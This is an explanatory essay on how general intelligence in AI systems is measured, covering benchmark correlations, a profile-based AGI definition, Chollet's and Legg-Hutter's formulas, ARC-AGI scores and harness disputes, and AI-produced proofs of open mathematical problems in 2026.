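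These results support a general factor because models that lead in "knowledge" usually also lead in "reasoning". The same correlation makes it less clear that each benchmark measures the ability it is named after. If a model gains ten points on a reasoning benchmark, we can't tell from the score whether its reasoning improved or whether it got better in some way that helps on nearly every test. The results are stronger evidence for something general than for the named abilities, whereas the usual argument from scores to general intelligence establishes those abilities first and then adds them up.

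Reasoning and knowledge could still be different things even if their scores are correlated, just as arm length and leg length are correlated across people. If every developer works on knowledge and reasoning at the same time, models will differ little in the balance between them, and correlations won't separate the two. Epoch AI's figures suggest that the labels have some meaning, since the median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the general factor before comparing labels. Removing it might have revealed smaller differences.

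Some of the correlation between benchmarks comes from their format. In one analysis, benchmarks that shared a scoring format, such as multiple choice, tended to correlate more strongly, and this effect was about twice as large as the effect of sharing a label. Labels can also be misleading. One question in BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, describes Maria and John as often going to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ's accuracy score agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other tests of bias.

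Desai and colleagues got similar results for models released before and after October 2024, so a long span of release dates is probably not the main explanation for the general factor they found. But they used only tests in English, or at least in Latin characters, and only tasks that a model completes in a single reply. The factor covers many subjects, but it may not extend to a week's work on a project or to learning a new job.

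### One ability or many improved together?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who increases it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers improve all of them because customers want them all. This resembles the dispute between Spearman and Thomson, except that here developers' choices can produce the correlations.

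Epoch AI found one large component in its data, which explained about half of the variance, and a much smaller one of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on the smaller component were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and its models had not also become exceptional at mathematics.

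In the deep world, rising scores are good evidence that models will also improve at tasks nobody has tested. In the contingent world, progress can still be very broad, but developers need new training data and computing for each part of it. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual and seeing whether the results follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model.

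Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can compare models that have no benchmarks in common. On a scale that gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5 at about 162 in June 2026. The best score had risen about 12 points in ten months, more than half the difference between the two reference models. The index is useful for measuring the pace of progress, but no score on it corresponds to AGI, and it reflects only the abilities that its benchmarks test.

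### Scoring a profile of abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to supply such a point. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. To measure it, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analysis of human tests. The theory places g at the top, broad abilities such as memory and visual processing below it, and narrower abilities below those.

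Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each a maximum of ten points. A system with all 100 points counts as AGI. They tested GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
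| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The tests for memory storage include asking a system about a conversation from the day before, or to apply a format that a colleague explained earlier in the week. Both models scored zero. A study of correlations would miss this weakness because the two models don't differ in it. A profile can reveal what all systems lack because it compares them with people as well as with one another.

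The project's website, *A Definition of AGI*, gives the same two totals. They are old, and the best models of late 2026 would presumably score higher. But better mathematics or writing wouldn't raise the total, because GPT-5 already had full marks for both. The scale gives no extra credit for exceeding a well-educated adult, so a system that proves famous conjectures gets the same ten points for mathematics as one that has only mastered calculus.

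### Do the equal weights matter?

No theory requires memory storage and speed to count equally. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each had twice the weight of the other abilities, GPT-5's total would be 66% and GPT-4's would be 35%. If memory storage, memory retrieval and speed had double weight instead, the totals would be 49% and 26%. The choice of weights therefore heavily affects the claim that GPT-5 had come 57% of the way to AGI, but it has little effect on the evidence of progress, because GPT-5 is far ahead of GPT-4 either way.

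Adding up the points also lets a strength make up for a serious weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes this objection and proposes calculating the total under a range of rules, from lenient to strict. For example, a system that scores 90% on one ability and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50%, but its geometric mean (the square root of the two scores multiplied together) is only 30%. Under the geometric mean, GPT-5's total would be zero because one of its ten scores is zero. That seems too harsh for a system that millions of people find useful, but it reflects the idea that some abilities are indispensable.

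Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They call their weights "one of many possible configurations" and say they chose equal weights to prioritize breadth. They also warn that the total could mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile of scores alongside the total.

### Does a theory of human abilities fit machines?

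Psychologists arrived at the ten abilities by studying how people differ. Repeating a list of digits backwards is a useful test for people because those who do it well also tend to be good at holding other things in mind. But a simple program can reverse a million digits without being able to do anything else. As with chess, a task that requires a broad ability in people may not require it in a machine.

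Ilić and Gignac could not sort benchmark scores into the human categories, which is some evidence that these categories fit language models badly. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that AI may need a different range of tests from people, just as children need different tests from adults. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes much further and claims, as a theorem, that a general factor in language models has nothing in common with human g because it comes from training data, network design and sensitivity to wording. But the theorem only lists these causes and doesn't prove there are no others.

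Hendrycks and colleagues answer that a definition of general intelligence has to start with humans, because they are the only existing example of it. This is a reasonable defence of the ten abilities as a checklist. If AGI means doing what an educated adult can do, a system that can't remember what happened yesterday falls short, whether or not memory is a separate factor in machines. The argument is a weaker defence of the individual tests, because a machine may pass a test without having the ability that the test indicates in people.

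Hendrycks and colleagues are also wary of systems that use one ability to hide the lack of another, which they call "capability contortions". For instance, a model that can't permanently learn from a set of documents can keep them all in its working memory instead. They say that this is expensive and fails on tasks that take weeks. Krakauer is much less concerned about such aids. He compares testing a model without its tools to measuring the intelligence of a literate person who isn't allowed to write anything down. Whether notes and search engines should count depends on what we want to know. An employer cares about what the whole system can do, but someone asking whether a model learns as people do has good reason to test it without help.

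### Measuring generality without intelligence

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed "Levels of AGI", a scheme that rates a system's performance and generality separately. It compares performance with percentiles of skilled adults, and judges generality by whether the system handles one kind of task or a wide range. A chess program can have superhuman performance and no generality, so the scheme doesn't treat a very high score in one field as progress in all of them. However, it has no list of mental abilities and doesn't specify which tasks make up "a wide range". Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* describes the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues as an attempt to replace that vague phrase with a definite list.

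Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop the concept of intelligence altogether. They distinguish three assumptions that people often make together: that a system should do well on many tasks, that there is a fixed set of tasks which reveals intelligence, and that intelligence is a real property which explains the results. They accept only the first. In their definition, the generality of a model M is its expected performance over an environment of tasks,

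E(M) = E[f_M(t)],

where t is a task that someone draws at random from the environment Q and f_M(t) is how well M does on it, from 0 to 1.

They illustrate this with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot for a fixed test of handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The second looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence", which may not exist because the sports make conflicting demands. The third tries to do well on average across all three sports, and succeeds without settling whether athletic intelligence is real.

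An average doesn't show where a model fails, so Dhar and colleagues also look at how its success declines as tasks become harder. A model that solves everything up to a certain difficulty is more predictable than one that fails at random, even if both have the same average. They measure this kind of generality as the inverse of how widely a model's successes are spread over levels of difficulty. As they write it, though, the formula can oddly give a model a lower generality after it improves. If a model that solves every task up to some level learns to solve every task up to twice that level, its successes are more widely spread, so its generality falls by about 65%.

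Their main proposal doesn't depend on that formula, and it lets us measure how broadly a model succeeds without knowing whether Spearman or Thomson was right, which we can't determine from correlations. But someone still has to choose the environment Q. GPT-5 will look very general if Q consists of written questions with short answers, but much less so if half the tasks require remembering last week's work. Raji and colleagues raised a similar problem about collections of language tasks.

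## Tests built from unfamiliar tasks

Two systems can have the same average score over many tasks even if one learned them in an afternoon and the other needed the equivalent of centuries of practice. François Chollet thinks intelligence is how efficiently a system learns. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he proposed testing systems on tasks that neither they nor their developers had seen before, and he designed a set of such puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). AI systems have since reached high scores on all three versions of the test, which took about five years for the first version and about six months for the third.

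### Buying skill

Chollet argued that developers can give a system skill at a known task by supplying prior knowledge or data. For example, an engineer can work out the answer to an IQ test question and write a program that produces it, but only the engineer has used intelligence to solve the question.

Data can do the same. A program could play a video game by looking up the most similar situation in an enormous table and copying the move recorded there. With enough recorded situations it could play as well as anyone, but it would be useless at any other game. Chollet gives the real example of OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

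Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people, because nobody can practise for 45,000 years. To compare machines with people, Chollet wanted to take practice and prior knowledge into account, so he defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of both. In simplified form, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × difficulty / (priors + experience)].

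Value is how much we care about the task, and skill is the level that the system reaches. Priors are the part of the solution that the system contained before it started, and experience is the relevant new information it received while practising. Difficulty is how far the system has to go beyond its practice. If the simplest program that handles the practice examples also passes the test, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the total.

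Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2. The first needs 0.2 of experience and the second needs 0.6. With value and skill set to 1, the first scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 1.25 and the second scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.625, so the faster learner counts as twice as intelligent on this task.

Chollet defines priors, experience and difficulty by the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would do certain jobs. No general method can find those lengths, so a practical test can only approximate his formula. ARC measures skill on unfamiliar tasks, which are meant to keep priors and experience low. If a developer finds a way to make the tasks familiar, the score rises, and the test cannot subtract the effect of that preparation.

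Chollet did not present this as the only correct definition of intelligence. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. The tests are worth running even if only this weaker claim is true.

### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

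Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already tried to define intelligence without using humans as the standard. The measure in their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) adds up an agent's performance in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

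Nobody can calculate this sum exactly, because it has infinitely many terms and K(μ) is uncomputable. To find the shortest program for an environment, a researcher would have to run all the shorter ones to check that none of them works. Some of those programs never finish, and there is no general way to tell whether a program will never finish or is just slow. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", which means that longer calculations give better estimates but never one known to be exact. They accept that turning it into a practical test is not straightforward.

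The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify them with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. A hospital would presumably take a very long program to simulate, so it would get almost no weight, although many people would care more about an agent's performance there than in a million trivial games.

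Legg and Hutter's agent loses reward while it is learning, so slow learning lowers its score. But it keeps full credit for anything its designer built in, which Chollet's formula would count as priors. Chollet also rejects the idea of a single absolute scale. He argues that human intelligence is itself specialised. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route. He concludes that any measure needs a definite range of tasks, and that for now the only range we can sensibly use is the one that matters to humans.

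### An ARC puzzle

The original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, use coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle gives a few examples of an input grid and the matching output, and the solver has to produce the output for a new input. In one public puzzle, the inputs are 3 × 3 grids with some cells coloured and the rest black, and the outputs are 9 × 9. A person might solve it like this:

1. The output is three times as wide and three times as high as the input, so it divides into nine blocks of the input's size.
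2. Some blocks are entirely black. Each of the others is a copy of the whole input.
3. The copies are in the places where the input has coloured cells. If the input's top left cell is coloured, the top left block is a copy, and if that cell is black, the block is black.
4. If the new input has six coloured cells, the output therefore has six copies, with 36 coloured cells in all. The answer counts only if every cell is right.

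The puzzles avoid words and learned symbols and rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, which covers objects, small numbers, simple geometry and the idea that some things pursue goals. Chollet takes these to be roughly what people are born with, so a person and a machine should start with similar prior knowledge. Each puzzle has its own rule, which a solver can't find by memorising the answers to other puzzles.

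ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but made the rules more complicated. People need about 30 seconds for an average puzzle in the first version and about 300 seconds in the second, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

### An ARC-AGI-3 game

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. No instructions explain what the keys do or how to win.

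The first level of every game is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine the rules the player has already discovered. One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but a new player has to discover this by trying things. ARC Prize describes how GPT-6 Astra played it in an experimental set-up that let the model write code. Astra first worked out how to move around and wrote a program to find routes through the maze. It later added rules for combat and then a model of how the patrols moved, and it used another program to check its predictions against what appeared on the screen.

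The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level,

level score = (h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the median number among the people who completed that level on their first attempt. If people needed 10 actions and the AI needed 100, it scores (10 / 100)² = 1%. If it needed 20, it scores 25%. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count as actions. To save money, official tests stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions. They would have cut off the AI in the first example after 50 actions, and it would have scored nothing for that level.

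Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score, the second for 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. Suppose that an AI completes three levels on which people needed 10, 20 and 30 actions, and that it needs 10, 25 and 60. Its level scores are 100%, 64% and 25%, and its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 20%.

The AI can earn slightly more than full marks for a level by beating the human number, but its score for the game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed, which here is 6/15, or 40%.

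These rules produce very low scores for weak players. A model that finished only the first level of every game, using three times as many actions as people do, would score about 0.7%.

ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and kept the games in which at least two of them completed every level. On that basis, it says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but OpenAI estimates from the logs of human play on the public games that the average tester scored 48%. A score of 100% represents a player who completes every level about as efficiently as the people who succeeded.

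### From near zero to saturation

For its first five years, ARC-AGI-1 seemed to confirm Chollet's view of language models. Their scores rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024 (Chollet, quoted in Willison, 2024), although they had improved greatly at almost everything else. Specialised programs did better. The winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and the best entry in 2024 reached 53.5% by training briefly on each puzzle's examples before answering.

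In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's usual $10,000 computing limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Unlike GPT-4o, o3 was trained to reason at length before answering. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the organisation tested o3 on 100 "semi-private" puzzles, which are unpublished but pass through the systems of the companies whose models ARC Prize tests. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles. Chollet still called the result a "step-function increase" and wrote that people would have to revise their intuitions about what AI could do.

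The extra computing does not reduce o3's intelligence under Chollet's formula, which counts information, not calculation, though he mentions that other versions of the formula could include computing. The extra computing does make a large practical difference. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy on ARC differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

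ARC-AGI-2 brought scores back down. Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that o3 scored 3% on it. In December, ARC Prize reported that a team from Nvidia had won that year's competition with 24%, at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

In the 2026 competition, much smaller systems achieved similar scores. Entrants had to run their programs offline on limited hardware and publish their code. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and that three other teams also passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but the grand prize for that test remains unclaimed.

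These are the main scores by general-purpose models on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. The standard harness is the same for every company, and provider settings are memory features that a company offers its own customers.

| Month | Model | Standard harness | Provider settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
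| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In March every leading model scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and there was little sign of improvement in the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Most of the rise on the standard harness came between July and September.

### The dispute over the harness

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and completed a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the score to the test's standard software, or harness. OpenAI's models reason privately before they reply, and the harness deleted that reasoning after every move. Sol could see its earlier moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again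 each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

OpenAI changed two settings. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, so the model can use it on later moves. Compaction replaces a conversation that has become too long with a summary, so the model keeps the main points of what it learned early. With both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI trains its models to work with these settings and uses them in its products. In its view, the standard harness handicaps the models by removing memory they would normally have.

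ARC Prize had good reason to use a minimal harness, because people can build much of the solution into a harness, and the score then partly measures their intelligence. In early tests, a harness that researchers at Duke University had designed around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game and then plan with it. By their own count, two Claude models together scored about 99% on the public games in July with this harness, without any change to the models. ARC Prize doesn't accept such scores as evidence of progress toward AGI, because the public games are easier than the private ones and anyone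 can study them in advance.

Retained reasoning and compaction differ from these harnesses because they contain no strategy for playing games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet saw "a potential parity issue" if companies used different settings, but found this acceptable if they clearly reported the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

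For comparisons with people, OpenAI has the better argument, because the human testers had no notepad but kept their memory between moves. For comparisons between models, a common set-up makes it easier to tell a better model from better software, though it may suit some companies' models more than others. In Faisal's figures, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 49.8% on the standard harness, about 20 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra, but is only 2.5 points behind when each model uses its provider's settings. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%.

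Comparing a new model's score under its provider's settings with an older model's score on the standard harness exaggerates progress. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports did this when they compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. On the standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

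The boundary between a model and its harness also changes over time. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper notes that step-by-step reasoning began as a technique that outsiders applied to GPT-3, and that OpenAI later built it into o1. If a memory feature is general enough to help with any long task, it seems reasonable to count it as part of the system.

### How Astra played

ARC Prize studied recordings of Astra's games and found that Astra turned each one into a compact set of symbols and rules. In s5i5, where the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms, Astra wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for three changes in order, with numbers standing for colours. Other notes recorded which spot on the screen controlled which part. Such notes are better evidence of learning than a score alone, because they contain rules that Astra could only have worked out by playing.

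With its provider's settings, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even when it won.

The action count measures only the experience a player gains within the game. Astra could reason for any length of time between moves, and its training didn't count. In Chollet's formula, training relevant to the games counts as part of the priors. Astra's low action counts therefore show that it made good use of what it saw in each game, but not how much relevant knowledge it started with. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses.

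ARC Prize gave several reasons for not calling Astra AGI. The games have a narrow format, their rules never involve chance, and each has a definite goal. The real world is more complicated and often has no fixed goal. ARC Prize had also said at the launch, before Astra's success, that a perfect score wouldn't be proof of AGI.

But the result does weaken one of ARC Prize's earlier arguments. In spring 2026, its paper described limited ability in new domains as a key reason reasoning models fell short of AGI, and the scores below 1% seemed to support this. Astra's scores remove that support. Failure at simple games that people can learn in minutes would count against a claim of general intelligence, so success removes that objection without establishing the claim.

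### Why resistance to preparation failed

These scores are fairly strong evidence of how the systems would do on new items. The best systems solved unpublished puzzles and games, and in the competition their developers had not even seen the puzzles. A company could in principle have kept copies of the semi-private tasks from earlier tests, but that can't explain the competition results, because those programs ran offline on hidden puzzles.

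A named ability such as efficient learning is harder to infer. ARC Prize believes that developers' training data came to cover ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 densely, intentionally or not. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning and repeat this millions of times. The private puzzles are still new, but they resemble something the model has practised. As evidence, ARC Prize quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This suggests that the model had seen plenty of ARC data, though it doesn't show how much the data helped.

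Hiding the test puzzles was therefore not enough once their format was public. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. That is more than ten times o3's score on the semi-private puzzles, but it doesn't show that such a small model is more generally intelligent than o3.

The competition systems also depended heavily on their designers. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that was built on an open Qwen model and scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the two public leaderboards. In the games, its agents tried short sequences of actions and saved confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. The team trained nothing on the test games, so the agents learned during play. But Frieder attributes the scores to many separate design and training choices, some of which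 were specific to ARC.

Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is stronger evidence of efficient learning, because Astra is a general-purpose model and ARC Prize deliberately made the private games different from the public ones. But outsiders can't inspect Astra's training, so they don't know how many similar games, if any, it was trained on.

A claim of general ability is broader still. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition of general intelligence tied too closely to one class of abstract puzzle may only measure aptitude for those puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 partly addresses this by requiring test-takers to explore and discover goals, which few written tests do. But people usually finish its games in under ten minutes, while learning a job can take months, and much of it involves other people and goals that nobody has stated clearly.

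The fast improvement may reflect better learning in general or, as with other benchmarks, better preparation for the test. The first scores on a new format are the best way to tell which, because developers have had the least time to prepare. ARC-AGI-3's launch scores could have helped, but the standard harness makes them hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its normal memory, scored 38.3% in July, not far below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, so the near-zero scores in March may have understated what models could already do.

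ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not just applying known ones. If models with their ordinary memory settings do well in the first week, that would be good evidence that they can learn beyond the formats they have practised. If they start near zero and do well only months later, preparation for the test will more likely explain the improvement.

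## Solved open problems as evidence beyond test sets

An open problem in mathematics, unlike a benchmark question, has no known answer that a model could have memorised. Mathematicians can also check a model's proof without knowing how the model was trained. AI systems solved a great many open problems in 2026, including some of the most famous. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models in November to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a stronger form of an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

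Researchers have to make sure that a problem is really open. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice-president, posted that GPT-5 had solved several problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had instead found solutions in published papers that the keeper of a list of Erdős problems had missed, and Weil deleted the post. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* mentions the backlash against his claim in its report on a later, genuine success. In 2026 an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart.

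### From FrontierMath to new theorems

FrontierMath falls between school tests and open problems. Mathematicians wrote its problems for the benchmark and kept most of them unpublished, but they know the answers. Each problem has a definite answer, such as a large number, which a computer can compare with the model's. A model can therefore score a point with an incomplete argument that happens to reach the right answer.

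When Epoch AI released the benchmark in November 2024, leading models solved under 2% of it. The writer Benjamin Todd, more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, predicted 32% by the end of 2026. Todd reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the best score had reached 94% by September. On Tier 4, the hardest part, OpenAI lists 73.2% for Claude Opus 5, 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

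OpenAI's secret funding of FrontierMath gave outsiders some reason to distrust these scores. But in August 2026 an internal version of Astra produced new results on ten open problems, in fields from group theory to cryptography. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the text Astra generated to find them would have cost customers about $2,000 in total. People then used the same model to turn the arguments into papers. Astra could not have got these proofs from leaked FrontierMath answers, though such answers could have raised its score on that benchmark.

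To test properly whether FrontierMath scores predict success on open problems, researchers would need to have many models attempt the same problems and compare the results with the models' scores. Epoch AI has begun to build suitable lists of problems. Its *About FrontierMath* describes one that uses mathematicians' opinions to sort open problems by significance, so that solving a minor puzzle doesn't count as much as settling a central conjecture.

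### The October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that solve or make progress on 372 math problems. An unreleased model produced them, in most cases from a single prompt to a single AI agent, Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

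OpenAI also said that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, a figure reported in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The success rate was therefore about

372 / 4,000 = 9.3%.

The share of problems that the model solved completely must be lower, because the 372 include cases of partial progress.

Readers need the number of attempts to tell whether the model solves most of the problems it tries or very few. Ten successes, like those of August, would be a success rate of 83% after 12 attempts but under 1% after 1,200. The number of attempts also affects how many mistakes to expect. The model made no progress on roughly 3,600 problems. If the people and programs checking its work had wrongly accepted 1% of those failures, they would have added about 36 false results to the list, about a tenth of its length.

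The successes are unlikely to be flukes, even though the success rate is low. A model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, but it has practically no chance of producing a long, valid proof by luck. Solving 9% of problems that specialists had left unsolved is also very different from scoring 9% on an exam. Whether the model would do as well on other open problems depends on how OpenAI chose the 4,000. The selection probably favoured questions that can be stated briefly and precisely.

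A day after releasing the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three included code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts included Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

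Even with Lean, someone has to confirm that the code states the same theorem as the paper. TheHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon, quotes Xena's finding that the two differ in about 38 of 290 cases. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the Lean code covers only a weaker corollary. OpenAI had not said otherwise, and some of its Lean code was probably unfinished. Translating a proof into Lean can be a huge job. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* reports that the 18-page proof on unit distances became 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it used a deep earlier result that nobody had yet translated.

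### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Later that month, AI systems overturned a basic assumption of computer science. It concerns 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle. A small example is

(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D).

The solver has to decide whether some choice of true or false for each letter makes every bracket true. With n letters there are 2ⁿ possible choices, about a thousand for 10 letters and a million for 20. Researchers had found algorithms that need far fewer steps, but the number of steps still grew exponentially with n. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that this is true of every algorithm for the problem. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis is that there is a fixed number c, greater than zero, such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

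On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains it in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out constants and less important factors, it needs about

2^(n × log log n / √(log n))

steps. The number that multiplies n is no longer fixed. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when n is 2^16, a half when n is 2^256, and a sixteenth when n is 2^65,536. It eventually falls below any c that anyone could name, so the hypothesis is false.

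Anthropic's models had found a similar algorithm independently. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) dates the discovery to 16 October and says that an internal Claude model made it with no human input, while generating 14 million tokens (short pieces of text). Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The model still relied on human knowledge, because people had posed the question and the paper cites 92 earlier works. But it can't have copied the algorithm from those works, since much research had assumed that no such algorithm existed.

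Both companies checked their proofs in Lean. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, by Stefan Szeider, finds that OpenAI's Lean code correctly states the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, which is a useful further check because a person has to follow a proof's main ideas to simplify it.

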